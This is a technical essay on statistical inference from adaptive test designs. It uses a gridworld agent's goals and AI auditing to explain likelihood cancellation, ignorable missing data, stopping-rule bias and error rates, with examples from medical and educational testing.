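The evaluator ran Scenario 2 because the gridworld agent took the coin in Scenario 1. She then correctly calculated the posterior as if she had planned both trials beforehand. When she compares two goals, the probability that she would pick a particular scenario cancels, as long as the way she picks it meets certain conditions. Statisticians call a design that meets these conditions ignorable, but an evaluator can violate them without noticing.

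### Why the selection rule cancels

Let $u_k$ be the scenario in trial $k$, $x_k$ the agent's answer, and $h_{k-1}$ everything on record before that trial. The selection rule gives each scenario a probability $q(u_k \mid h_{k-1})$, which is 1 or 0 if the rule leaves nothing to chance. The record grows one step at a time, as the evaluator picks a scenario, the agent answers, and the evaluator picks again in the light of the answer. The probability of the whole record under a goal $g$ is the product of these steps:

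$$P(\text{record} \mid g) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} q(u_k \mid h_{k-1})\; P(x_k \mid u_k, g).$$

The $q$ terms describe the evaluator and the $P$ terms describe the agent, so only the $P$ terms contain the goal. For a rival goal $g'$ and the same record, the $q$ terms are the same numbers. They therefore cancel when the evaluator divides one probability by the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid g)}{P(\text{record} \mid g')} = \frac{\prod_k q(u_k \mid h_{k-1}) \prod_k P(x_k \mid u_k, g)}{\prod_k q(u_k \mid h_{k-1}) \prod_k P(x_k \mid u_k, g')} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_k \mid u_k, g)}{P(x_k \mid u_k, g')}.$$

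The result is the same as for a fixed suite with the same scenarios and answers. A stopping rule adds one factor per trial, the probability of stopping or continuing given the record so far, and this factor cancels in the same way. Nitinawarat and colleagues write the probability of a record in this form for their adaptive tests.

Counting agents gives the same result without algebra. Suppose that after a coin in Scenario 1 the rule picks Scenario 2 with probability 0.8 and Scenario 3 with probability 0.2. Suppose also that there are 10,000 agents, 2,500 with each goal. The agents whose record is "coin in Scenario 1, then Scenario 2, then the silver coin" would include 2,500 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,620 coin-seekers, 180 gold-seekers, and 100 of each kind of wall-seeker, so coin-seekers would make up 81% of the 2,000. If the rule always picked Scenario 2 after a coin, the counts would be 2,025,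 225, 125 and 125. Coin-seekers would still make up 81%, because the random choice removes a fifth of every group.

The choice of scenario can still be evidence about the agent's goal for someone who knows nothing else. Suppose the rule reverses its preference after a wall in Scenario 1, picking Scenario 3 with probability 0.8 and Scenario 2 with probability 0.2. Scenario 2 then comes second for 74% of coin-seekers and 26% of wall-seekers. Someone who heard only that the evaluator had moved on to Scenario 2 would have some reason to suspect the agent wants objects. But the choice depends on the agent's goal only through the answer to Scenario 1, so it adds no evidence for someone who has already taken that answer into account.

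### Three premises

The cancellation depends on these premises:

1. Each choice depends only on the recorded history. Given the record so far, the probability of the next scenario is the same whatever the agent's goal.
2. Each answer depends only on the current scenario and the goal, and earlier trials make no difference to it.
3. The selection rule carries no further information about the goal. Learning its details, such as where its stopping threshold lies, would not change anyone's view of what the agent wants.

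In *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, Kristensen and Parner (2025) call a design well-behaved if it satisfies the first two premises. They use the same steps as above to prove that the likelihood in a well-behaved design is proportional to the likelihood in a fixed design. Their examples include medical trials that set each patient's dose according to how earlier patients responded.

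None of the premises requires anyone to know the selection rule. A human evaluator who follows a hunch couldn't write down $q$, but the $q$ terms still cancel if the hunch was based only on the record. Other people will find that condition harder to check, which is a reason to keep a log.

Of the three, the premise about answers is the easiest to relax. If earlier trials affect the agent, the evaluator can replace $P(x_k \mid u_k, g)$ with $P(x_k \mid u_k, h_{k-1}, g)$, the probability of the answer given everything that came before, and the selection terms still cancel. However, she now needs these more complicated probabilities. Suppose an agent remembers its first trial of Scenario 1 and repeats what it did there. Two coins in a row are then evidence of only nine to one for A (coins) over C (right-hand wall), because the second coin was certain after the first. Treating the trials as independent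 would give 81 to one.

A language model in a conversation is always in this position, since each reply depends on all the messages before it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting the whole conversation as one trial, taking the judge model's score as the answer, and starting the next conversation from scratch. The scenario is then the auditor model together with its instructions, and each goal hypothesis must assign a probability to the score this auditor would obtain.

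Evaluators also make choices during a trial, such as when to end it. Commenges and Gégout-Petit, in *Likelihood inference for incompletely observed stochastic processes*, extend the theory to events that unfold continuously. They require that whether the observer is watching at any moment depends only on what the observer has seen up to then. A conversation test that ends as soon as the behavior under study appears can meet this condition, provided the evaluator counts the turns without that behavior as well as the last one.

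### Unrun trials as missing data

These ideas go back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data incomplete. An adaptive suite produces incomplete data by design. If the evaluator had run Scenario 3, the agent would have moved right or left, but that result is missing because she chose not to run it.

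Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, set out Rubin's conditions for educational tests. Let $x_{\text{obs}}$ be the answers on record, $x_{\text{mis}}$ the answers that the test-taker would have given to the other questions, $m$ the pattern of gaps, and $\phi$ the settings of the process that creates the gaps. The data are missing at random if

$$P_\phi(m \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P_\phi(m \mid x_{\text{obs}}) \quad \text{for every possible } x_{\text{mis}},$$

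so the gaps may depend on the answers the evaluator has, but not on the ones she lacks. The settings $\phi$ must also be distinct from whatever she wants to learn. This means that any value of $\phi$ can go with any goal, and for a Bayesian it means that the prior treats the two as independent. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which a Bayesian, or anyone who compares likelihoods, may ignore the process behind the gaps. In the gridworld, missing at random corresponds to the premise about choices, and distinctness to the premise that the rule carries no further information.

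A sampling-distribution inference is about how often a procedure would give a result like this one if someone repeated it many times with the same underlying truth. For these inferences, Rubin also required the data to be "observed at random", meaning that the pattern of gaps may not depend on the recorded answers either. Even then, the inference generally applies only to repetitions with the same pattern of gaps.

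*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2005) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives every patient one test, and a second only if the first is positive. If a patient's first result is negative, the second is missing no matter what it would have been, so the data are missing at random. But whether it is missing depends on the first result, so the data fail the stronger condition. The same is true for any evaluator whose selection rule uses earlier answers, including the gridworld evaluator who runs Scenario 2 only after a coin. Such an evaluator can ignore the rule when calculating a posterior, but must account for it when reporting a false-positive rate.

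Claims that adaptive data are "missing at random" therefore need to state what kind of inference they support. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complain that writers have used the term inconsistently and have been unclear about what they mean by valid inference. Eggen and Verhelst caution that Rubin's weaker conditions guarantee that a comparison of likelihoods is correct, but not that estimates from those likelihoods will have the usual good properties, such as approaching the true value as data accumulate.

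### One success out of five

Suppose the evaluator runs Scenario 1 five times and reports only that "the agent took the coin". A reader who assumes there was one trial will calculate that this favors A (coins) over C (right-hand wall) by 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. But the evaluator could have made the same report whenever at least one of the five trials ended with a coin. That happens with probability $1 - 0.1^5 = 0.99999$ for a coin-seeker and $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$ for an agent that wants the right-hand wall, so the report favors A by only about 2.4 to one. With all four goals considered, A and B (gold things) each have a posterior of 35% instead of 45%, and C and D (nearest wall) each have 15% instead of 5%.

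The complete record would be far more informative, because each coin multiplies the odds of A over C by nine and each wall divides them by nine. Five coins would favor A by 59,049 to one. Three coins and two walls would favor A by nine to one, so the misleading report would happen to be right. One coin and four walls would favor C by 729 to one.

The evaluator has broken the premise about choices, because what she recorded depended on answers she left out. Jaeger describes the general mistake as confusing the fact that something happened with the fact that somebody observed it. He cites the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. The contestant picks the first door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens the third, which is empty. Someone who considers only that the third door is empty will give the other two equal chances. The second door actually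 has a two-thirds chance, because the host would never have opened the door with the prize. A reader of the gridworld report likewise has to ask what the evaluator would have reported if the agent had behaved differently.

The decision to stop early can be ignored if it depends only on recorded answers. Suppose the evaluator repeats Scenario 1 until coins outnumber walls, and gets a wall, a coin and a coin. She reports all three answers, which favor A over C by nine to one, and that calculation is correct. Now suppose a colleague runs five trials and gets a wall, a coin, a coin, a wall and a wall. He notices that the share of coins was highest after the third trial, deletes the last two answers, and submits a record identical to hers, although his five answers favor C over A by nine to one. Kristensen and Parner use a trial of this kind as their example of a design that isn't well-behaved,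 because the cut-off point depends on results that came after it.

In conversation tests, the same thing can happen unintentionally. Suppose an auditor model sends a message, gets an unremarkable reply, and keeps going back to try other wordings until the tested model produces something striking. If the judge model sees only the final branch, its score has the same defect as the report of one coin. With five branches, and a striking reply 90% likely per branch under one goal and 10% under the other, the evidence again favors the first goal by 2.4 to one, although it looks like nine to one. The evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping and scoring all five branches.

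Whether a lost trial biases the results depends on why it was lost. Random computer crashes shorten the record without biasing it. Discarding trials that run out of time is riskier. One of the CoinRun agents that Armstrong and colleagues examined jumped against the right-hand wall forever, and an evaluator who discarded unfinished levels would have lost some of the best evidence against a coin goal. In *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, Mislevy and Wu (1996) examine whether an examiner may ignore the gaps left by omitted answers, time limits and tests that let people choose their questions. A student who skips a question probably expected to get it wrong, so the gap depends on the missing answer. When a language model declines to answer, the safest course is to record the refusal as an answer and give it a probability under each goal.

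### Choosing from outside knowledge

Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, classify educational tests by where the information for choosing questions comes from. Selection is internal if it uses the test-taker's earlier answers on the same test. It is external if it uses something collected separately, such as the person's education level. Write $r$ for the route a person takes through the test, $\theta$ for the person's ability and $y$ for the answers. Internal selection satisfies

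$$P(r \mid \theta, y) = P(r \mid y),$$

which means that once the answers are known, the route reveals nothing more about ability. With external selection the equation fails, because a person whom the examiner sent to the hard questions on account of a university degree is probably stronger than the answers alone suggest. An examiner can safely ignore internal selection, provided that the analysis includes all the answers that determined the route. External selection has to go into the analysis as well.

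An auditor who chooses tests using undisclosed knowledge of how a system was trained is selecting externally. In the gridworld, suppose an auditor has seen training records that show, with 80% reliability, whether the agent wants objects or walls. She runs Scenario 2 if they point to objects and Scenario 3 if they point to walls. Her published report contains one trial of Scenario 2, in which the agent took the silver coin. A reader who ignores the choice of scenario calculates 45% for A (coins), 5% for B (gold things) and 25% each for C (right-hand wall) and D (nearest wall). But the auditor would have chosen Scenario 2 with probability 0.8 under A or B and 0.2 under C or D. A reader who includes these probabilities gets a posterior of 72% for A, 8% for B and 10% each for C and D.

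The auditor gets the same figures without any correction. Her training records gave her a prior of 40% each for A and B and 10% each for C and D, and the silver coin changes these to 72%, 8%, 10% and 10%. She learns nothing new from her own choice of scenario. So a design can be ignorable for the person who ran the test but not for someone reading about it. Disclosing the training records and how reliable they are removes this difference. A reader who starts from the auditor's prior and also treats her choice of Scenario 2 as a clue would count the same records twice, raising A to 85%.

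Langosco and colleagues used this kind of outside knowledge when the critic's values led them to test whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the end wall. They published those values with the test, and all 114 results supported the same answer, so a reader who ignored the reason for the test would reach the same conclusion.

Knowledge about particular answers is more harmful. An auditor may have learned from unreported trial runs that an agent heads for the coin in one grid and ignores it in nine others. If she then tests only that one grid, her choice depends on answers missing from the record, and no statement of her prior over goals will correct for this. Her result has the same flaw as the report of one success out of five, except that the failures came before the official test began.

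### Estimating behavior probabilities from the same tests

The gridworld calculations used the 90% and 50% in the table as known probabilities. For a real system, we must estimate such probabilities, and the most convenient data are often the results of the adaptive tests themselves. Educational testers have faced this problem for decades, because they estimate the difficulty of questions from exams in which each person saw only some of the questions. In a multistage test, for example, everyone takes the same first block of questions, and people with high scores then get a harder block than people with low scores.

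Jewsbury and colleagues report that an earlier proof by the psychometrician Cees Glas and later work by Mislevy and Wu both showed that adaptive tests of a single ability satisfy Rubin's conditions for ignoring how the tests were chosen. The proof requires the analyst to keep the answers that determined the routes.

The gridworld shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the evaluator tests 50 agents that want coins and 50 that want the right-hand wall, without knowing which is which, and runs Scenario 2 only for agents that took the coin in Scenario 1. On average, 45 coin-seekers and 5 wall-seekers reach Scenario 2. If coin-seekers take the silver coin 90% of the time and wall-seekers 50%, then 86% of these agents take it. The evaluator knows the wall-seekers' rate and wants to estimate the coin-seekers' rate, $p$. If she has discarded the Scenario 1 answers, she'll assume that half of the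 agents in Scenario 2 are coin-seekers. She'll solve $0.5p + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.86$ and get 1.22, which is impossible. With the Scenario 1 answers, she knows that about nine in ten are coin-seekers, so she solves $0.9p + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$ and gets the correct 0.9.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and count the routing answers twice. Jewsbury and colleagues simulated both errors, repeating each simulation 100 times. In one design, 60,000 simulated test-takers got an easy, medium or hard second block depending on their answers in the first. In the other, three groups of 20,000 with low, medium and high ability got the same kinds of block according to their group. The researchers analyzed each data set both as a single population, ignoring the route, and as a separate population for each route. The table gives the average error in the estimates of $a$, the sharpness of a question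 in item response theory.

| What determined the second block | Block | Error with a single population | Error with a population per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers | Easy | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Earlier answers | Medium | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Earlier answers | Hard | −0.01 | 0.67 |
| Outside information | Easy | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Outside information | Medium | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Outside information | Hard | −0.20 | 0.00 |

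Each analysis is nearly free of error for one design but wrong for the other. The larger errors come from treating test-takers routed by their earlier answers as separate populations, which counts the first block's answers twice, once as answers and again as group membership. Many real tests mix the two kinds of selection. Jewsbury and colleagues give the example of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, an international survey of adult skills that chooses questions by a person's earlier answers and also by education, native language and familiarity with computers. They conclude that analysts should model the background information and ignore the adaptive path. An AI auditor who chooses the first tests from training records and later ones from the system's answers is mixing the same two kinds of selection and can follow the same advice.

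Conditional maximum likelihood does not have this protection. It removes ability from the calculation by holding each person's total score fixed, and Eggen and Verhelst point out that it needs a separate justification. Glas found that the standard form of the method gives severely biased results in multistage tests. In *Conditional statistical inference with multistage testing designs*, Zwitser and Maris later adapted it to account for the routing. They also point out that multistage tests let examiners build the blocks on expert judgment and estimate the properties of the questions after the test. Anyone testing for goals would probably have to work this way, since there is no bank of goal scenarios with known behavior probabilities. They would still need a good statistical model of how each goal shows in behavior.

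The cancellation is little help when that model is wrong. Suppose that agents wanting the right-hand wall take the silver coin in Scenario 2 80% of the time, perhaps because of a habit from training, while the evaluator's table gives 50%. One such agent happens to take the coin in Scenario 1, which puts A (coins) ahead of C (right-hand wall) by nine to one, and the selection rule then runs Scenario 2 another 20 times. A typical result is 16 silver coins and 4 gold rings, and the evaluator's formula then gives odds of about 175 to one for A. The selection terms have canceled correctly, but the rule has spent nearly all the trials in the one scenario where the table is wrong. A fixed suite that gave a third of its trials to Scenario 1 would have strongly favored C. Kristensen and Parner note that when the truth lies outside the model, the posterior moves towards whatever in the model is closest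 to the truth as the record grows. Which goal is closest can depend on the mix of scenarios, so under a wrong model the selection rule can determine which goal the evaluator infers. Fixed suites can have a bad mix too, but it is the same for every system, and anyone can inspect it in advance.

### Two investigators with identical data

Kristensen and Parner argue mainly against a broader claim, that a Bayesian never needs to worry about how a study was designed. They quote a 2024 review in *The Lancet* and a blog post by the statistician Frank Harrell, which both say that the rule for stopping a trial doesn't affect the posterior. They test this with a puzzle about two investigators who measure the same unknown effect. Both begin with five observations. The fixed investigator always collects five more. The adaptive investigator stops if the average of the first five is above 1, and otherwise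 collects five more.

In their simulated example, the true effect is 2 and observations vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. The first five observations average 0.77, so the adaptive investigator continues, and both investigators end up with the same ten observations, which average 0.88. Both start with the same prior, centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard Bayesian analysis therefore gives both an estimate of 0.89, as the cancellation implies.

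Kristensen and Parner build on an objection by the statistician Stephen Senn, who asked why the two would run different studies if they agreed about everything. The choice of design may reflect what an investigator believes about the effect. Kristensen and Parner therefore treat the threshold $\psi$ as an unknown quantity with its own prior, which may depend on the effect $\theta$. The adaptive investigator's posterior is then

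$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, P(y \mid \theta) \int P(\text{continue} \mid y, \psi)\, P(\psi \mid \theta)\, d\psi.$$

If the threshold doesn't depend on the effect, the integral is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels. The integral doesn't cancel if investigators tend to set higher thresholds when the effect is larger, because a study that continued probably had a high threshold, and a high threshold suggests a large effect. Kristensen and Parner assume that the threshold equals the effect minus 0.5, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The adaptive investigator's estimate then rises from 0.89 to 1.62. The fixed investigator's estimate stays at 0.89, because the fixed study would have continued in any case.

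This proves that the general claim is false, since two people with identical data and the same prior can be right to reach different conclusions. But the size of the shift depends on a strong assumption. The analyst's prior allows the effect to lie anywhere within several units, while the person who set the threshold apparently knew the effect to within about a tenth. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2, Kristensen and Parner's formula gives 1.05. Their example also isn't evidence that the correction works. The correction moved the estimate closer to the true effect of 2, but under the assumed link an effect of 2 would go with a threshold near 1.5, and the simulated study used 1.

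The integral also averages over all the thresholds the adaptive investigator might have used, even though that investigator knows the threshold was 1. Under the assumed link, a threshold of 1 suggests an effect of about 1.5, and combining this with the ten observations gives an estimate of about 1.48. The decision to continue adds no information, because continuing was certain given the known threshold and a first average of 0.77. The fixed investigator, if told about the threshold and the link, would also arrive at 1.48. All the extra information came from the value of the threshold, which an investigator can include in the prior.

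A Bayesian may therefore ignore a selection or stopping rule that depended only on the record, provided that the prior includes whatever the rule's settings reveal. In goal attribution, the settings could reveal a good deal. If an audit team stops at 80% certainty for systems it trusts but requires 99% for systems it suspects, a reader who sees the 99% threshold learns that the team was suspicious. This is evidence about the goal only to the extent that the team's suspicions tend to be right. Kristensen and Parner suggest asking medical experts both what effect they expect and when they would stop a trial, to find out whether the two are related in practice. Audit teams could do something similar by writing down, before each test, their probability for each goal and the reason for their threshold.

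## Error rates and biased estimates under adaptive selection

Suppose the evaluator runs Scenario 2 twelve times, and the agent takes the silver coin nine times and the gold ring three times, including on the last trial. She tests the hypothesis that the agent is indifferent between the two objects, as an agent heading for a wall would be. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the recorded one. If she had planned twelve trials, the p-value is the chance that an indifferent agent takes nine or more coins out of twelve, which is 7.3%. If she had planned to continue until the third ring, it is the chance that nine or more coins come before the third ring, which is 3.3%. The same twelve choices are therefore significant evidence against indifference at the usual 5% level only under the second plan.

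The likelihood ratio, by contrast, is the same under both plans. If the agent takes the coin at a rate $\theta$, the probability of nine coins and three rings is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the second, which allows fewer orders because a ring has to come last. The constants cancel in the ratio, which favors A (coins) over C (right-hand wall) by 1.6 to one.

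A p-value is a sampling-distribution inference, so the evaluator can't ignore her design. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) defines the false-positive rate, or Type I error rate, as how often a test would wrongly reject a true hypothesis over a long run of repeated samples. Such a rate adds up the probabilities of all the records that would have led to the wrong conclusion:

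$$P(\text{error} \mid g) = \sum_{\text{misleading records}} \; \prod_{k} q(u_k \mid h_{k-1})\, P(x_k \mid u_k, g).$$

The selection probabilities $q$ canceled when the evaluator compared two goals on one record. Here she sums over many records, each with its own $q$ terms, so these terms don't cancel.

### What a fixed suite allows

Exact intervals and tests are easy to calculate when the evaluator settles the plan before testing. If she plans 20 trials of Scenario 1 and the agent takes the coin in 18, the exact 95% binomial interval for its rate is 68% to 99%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. To reject the hypothesis that the agent takes the coin at most half the time, using an exact test at the 5% level, she needs at least 15 coins in 20 trials. An agent that takes the coin exactly half the time does this in 2.1% of tests.

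These calculations assume independent trials and a constant rate, but they don't use the 90% and 50% in the table of goal hypotheses, so an evaluator who has those figures wrong can still trust the interval. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes the setting that most classical methods assume: a predetermined sample, no unplanned looks, complete reporting and an analysis chosen beforehand. A fixed suite can meet all of these conditions.

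Fixed suites often violate the independence assumption. An evaluator who writes 10 templates and fills each with 20 sets of names and places has 200 scenarios, but the system may respond to the template and ignore the names. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of scenarios per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same template. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 10.5, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. For a behavior that appears in half the scenarios, the margin of error grows from 7 percentage points to 22.

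The scenarios also usually don't represent any defined population. Armstrong and colleagues ran their CoinRun agent on 50,000 levels, which gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points if the levels are independent draws. That margin applies to the levels the game's program generates, which anyone can see by running it. The 181 starting instructions in Petri 2.0 aren't a random sample from any such population. Repeating each one many times would show how much the tested system's answers vary on those instructions, but no confidence interval could extend the result to the situations the system will meet in use.

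Suites also tend to score many behaviors at once. If a harmless system gets 20 independent scores, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of behaviors, giving 0.25% each, but this makes real effects harder to detect. In the coin test, the evaluator would need 17 coins out of 20 instead of 15. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) discusses the same problem in medicine, where doctors record tumor shrinkage, survival and side effects for each patient. One of Pocock's solutions is to treat one measure as primary and use the others as an informal check. Adaptive suites have all these problems and some additional ones.

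### Repeated looks

The best-known of these comes from analyzing the data as they accumulate and stopping once the p-value falls below 5%. Pocock calculated the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced analyses, or "looks", in a comparison of two equally good treatments. He also gave the stricter threshold that brings the overall rate back to 5%.

| Looks | False-positive rate at 5% per look | Threshold per look for 5% overall |
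|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The epidemiologist Klim McPherson had already published nearly the same figures for ten looks in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting medical trials, gives a rate of about 19% for five interim analyses, but Pocock's table gives that rate for ten looks. Counting the final analysis as a sixth look would not explain the difference.

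With 100 looks the false positive rate is 37%, and with unlimited data it approaches 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) checked this by simulation for people who monitor online experiments continuously. The rate keeps growing because the test rejects the hypothesis for any large enough departure from it, and the size required shrinks as data accumulate, so chance eventually produces one that qualifies.

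Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, in which 23 of 67 patients responded to one and 31 of 59 to the other, for a p-value of about 4%. The difference would have been significant with one planned analysis, but five were planned, which lowered the threshold to 1.58%. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

An evaluator who moves between scenarios can be more likely to get a false positive than one who repeatedly tests a single scenario as data accumulate. Ten separate scenarios, each tested once at the 5% level, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower for ten tests of one scenario because those tests share most of their data, so their errors overlap.

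Comparing two precisely stated goals is much safer. The earlier rule of repeating Scenario 1 until coins outnumber walls ends with odds of nine to one for A over C. If the agent actually wants the right-hand wall, let $r$ be the chance that coins ever get one ahead. The first answer is a coin with probability 0.1. Otherwise it is a wall, and coins must then gain one on walls twice. So $r = 0.1 + 0.9r^2$, whose relevant solution is $r = 1/9$. Even with unlimited trials, the rule misleads the evaluator only 11% of the time, barely more often than a single trial would. In general, the probability that the evidence for a false hypothesis over the true one ever reaches $k$ to one is at most $1/k$, however the evaluator uses the record to choose scenarios. This is because, under the true hypothesis, the average likelihood ratio in favor of the false one stays at 1 after every trial. The bound holds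 only if the true hypothesis gives the right probabilities.

### Biased averages

Adaptive selection also distorts simple averages. Suppose an auditor has two grids, and in each the agent walks past the coin half the time. She runs each grid once. She then runs a third trial on the grid where the agent walked past, or on the first grid if the two results were the same, and reports the observed rate for each grid.

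If the agent walks past the coin in the first grid, that grid always gets a second trial, and its observed rate of walking past averages 75% over the two trials. If the agent takes the coin in both grids, the first grid also gets a second trial, and its rate averages 25%. If the agent takes the coin only in the first grid, that grid gets no second trial and its rate stays at 0%. These cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected rate is 43.75%, although the true rate is 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) gives the bias for the first grid as $-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true rates in the two grids.

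The bias arises because a scenario with a high early average gets more trials, which pull the average back towards the true rate, while one with a low early average gets fewer, so its average tends to stay low. Nie and colleagues proved that the average is never too high in expectation under two conditions. First, if the rule picks a scenario, it would also have picked it with a higher average. Second, if the rule passes over a scenario, the exact answers from that scenario don't affect its choice among the rest. An auditor who keeps returning to the scenarios that elicit a bad behavior will therefore tend to underestimate how often each one elicits it.

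Stopping rules can instead bias estimates upward. An auditor who runs a scenario up to three times, stopping when the behavior appears, will report a rate of 17% on average for a behavior that occurs 10% of the time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, distinguish four sources of bias: choosing what to sample, when to stop, which average to report, and which earlier moment to report it from. The colleague who deleted his last two answers because the share of coins had peaked introduced the fourth kind, which they call rewinding.

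*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) measures this bias for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. The algorithms it studies pick the option with the highest average plus a bonus for having few trials. When one option is clearly best, the estimate of its average has negligible bias, and the bias for the worse options is much smaller than their ordinary sampling error. When several options tie for best, the bias is nearly as large as the sampling error and shrinks very slowly. In an example with three tied options and 1,000 trials, a one-sided test at the 5% level falsely indicated 6.8% of the time that an option's true average was below the hypothesized value. With 10,000 trials, the rate was still about 6.6%.

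That is the direction an AI auditor should worry about, since a developer may want to show that a bad behavior is rarer than some limit. But the distortion is proportional to the spread of the outcomes, and yes-or-no answers have at most about half the spread of the outcomes in the example. The same formula would then give about 5.9%, although Wang and colleagues proved it only for normally distributed outcomes. In two-sided tests, the errors on the two sides nearly cancel. These distortions are all small compared with the 19% error rate from ten uncorrected looks.

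Wang and colleagues also use an identity that suggests an easy correction when many audits have the same true rate. Even under adaptive selection, the expected number of times a behavior appears equals its true rate times the expected number of trials. In the two-grid example, the first grid gets 1.75 trials on average, and the agent walks past the coin in an average of 0.875 of them, exactly half. An evaluator with many such audits should therefore divide the total number of times the behavior appeared by the total number of trials, because averaging the rates from separate audits preserves the bias.

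Estimates from the full likelihood can also fail. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, proved that an adaptive exam's ability estimate approaches the true value as the exam gets longer if questions differ only in difficulty. When questions also differ in sharpness, this can fail, as they showed with an exam whose questions become sharper without limit. Each sharper question moves the estimate by a smaller step, so the estimate may never recover from a run of wrong answers at the start, even if the test-taker answers everything else correctly. Real question banks have no such questions, and Chang and Ying proved that the estimate again approaches the true value if sharpness stays within fixed limits. But the example supports Eggen and Verhelst's caution about estimates from ignorable designs.

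### Finding a behavior and measuring its rate

An auditor who searches until a behavior appears is reporting a maximum, the worst behavior found. A behavior with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in 100 independent attempts 63% of the time, and almost always in 1,000. A behavior with a 0.1% chance appears at least once 10% of the time in 100 attempts and 63% of the time in 1,000. Whether the auditor finds a behavior may therefore depend more on the length of the search than on the system.

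An auditor's report that a behavior occurred is much more informative if it includes the number of attempts. Suppose a harmful goal would produce the behavior in 10% of attempts and a harmless one in 1%. If the behavior first appears on the seventh attempt, the evidence favors the harmful goal by 5.6 to one, but if it first appears on the sixtieth, the evidence favors the harmless goal by 28 to one.

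Attempts in a real search aren't independent, because the auditor keeps whatever worked best so far and varies it. The best scenario's score is then inflated because the auditor selected it for scoring highest. If 20 scenarios each have a true rate of 10% and the auditor runs each 10 times, there is a 77% chance that at least one shows the behavior three or more times. Reporting "up to 30%" for that scenario would give three times its true rate. The maximum still supports the claim that the system behaves this way in at least one situation, provided that the judge model scored the transcript correctly.

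### Remedies and their costs

Fresh trials are the most reliable remedy. The auditor uses the adaptive search to choose a scenario, then runs a preset number of new trials and reports only those. Because the new answers had no part in the choice, the binomial interval is valid again, but it applies to a scenario the auditor picked for being extreme, not to typical use. Rare behaviors require many new trials. For example, seeing a 1% behavior at least once with 95% probability takes 299. Nie and colleagues compared this kind of held-out data with an estimator that corrects for the selection rule, which requires knowing the rule.

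Another remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability that the rule would run that trial. Suppose half of a group of agents want coins and half want the right-hand wall, and 70% of the whole group would take the silver coin in Scenario 2. The evaluator runs Scenario 2 with probability 0.8 after a coin in Scenario 1 and 0.2 after a wall. Coin-seekers reach it more often, so 80% of the answers she collects are silver coins. If she counts each answer that followed a coin 1.25 times and each one that followed a wall five times, the estimate returns to 70% on average. The weighting adds noise, because a few answers count for so much. Out of 100 agents, about 50 would reach Scenario 2, and their weighted answers would give an estimate roughly as precise as one from 32 equally weighted answers.

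The method fails if some selection probability is zero, as when the evaluator never runs Scenario 2 after a wall. Wang and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be used with the deterministic algorithms they study. It is also impractical for an auditor who follows hunches and can't say how likely each choice was. An auditor model chooses its messages partly by chance, but each message has such a small probability that one or two answers would receive nearly all the weight.

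The evaluator can instead simulate the whole procedure under each goal hypothesis and count its errors. Medical researchers routinely simulate their trials in a similar way. *An adaptive two-arm clinical trial using early endpoints to inform decision making*, a study of an implant for torn shoulder tendons, reports 10,000 simulations with no treatment effect for each of three schedules, which had one, two or three early looks. The false-positive rates stayed close to the intended 2.5%.

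The error rates in the gridworld can be calculated by hand. If the test starts from equal priors and stops when one hypothesis reaches 80%, it always ends after two trials. It wrongly names A (coins) for 9% of agents that want gold things and for 5% of agents that want either wall. These figures depend on the table of probabilities. If agents that want the right-hand wall took the silver coin 80% of the time instead of 50%, the test would name A for 8% of them instead of 5%.

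No table gives the error rates for a language model talking to an auditor model, so evaluators would have to measure them by running complete audits on models with known goals. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5% would take 59 audits of harmless models, even if none of them produced a false alarm.

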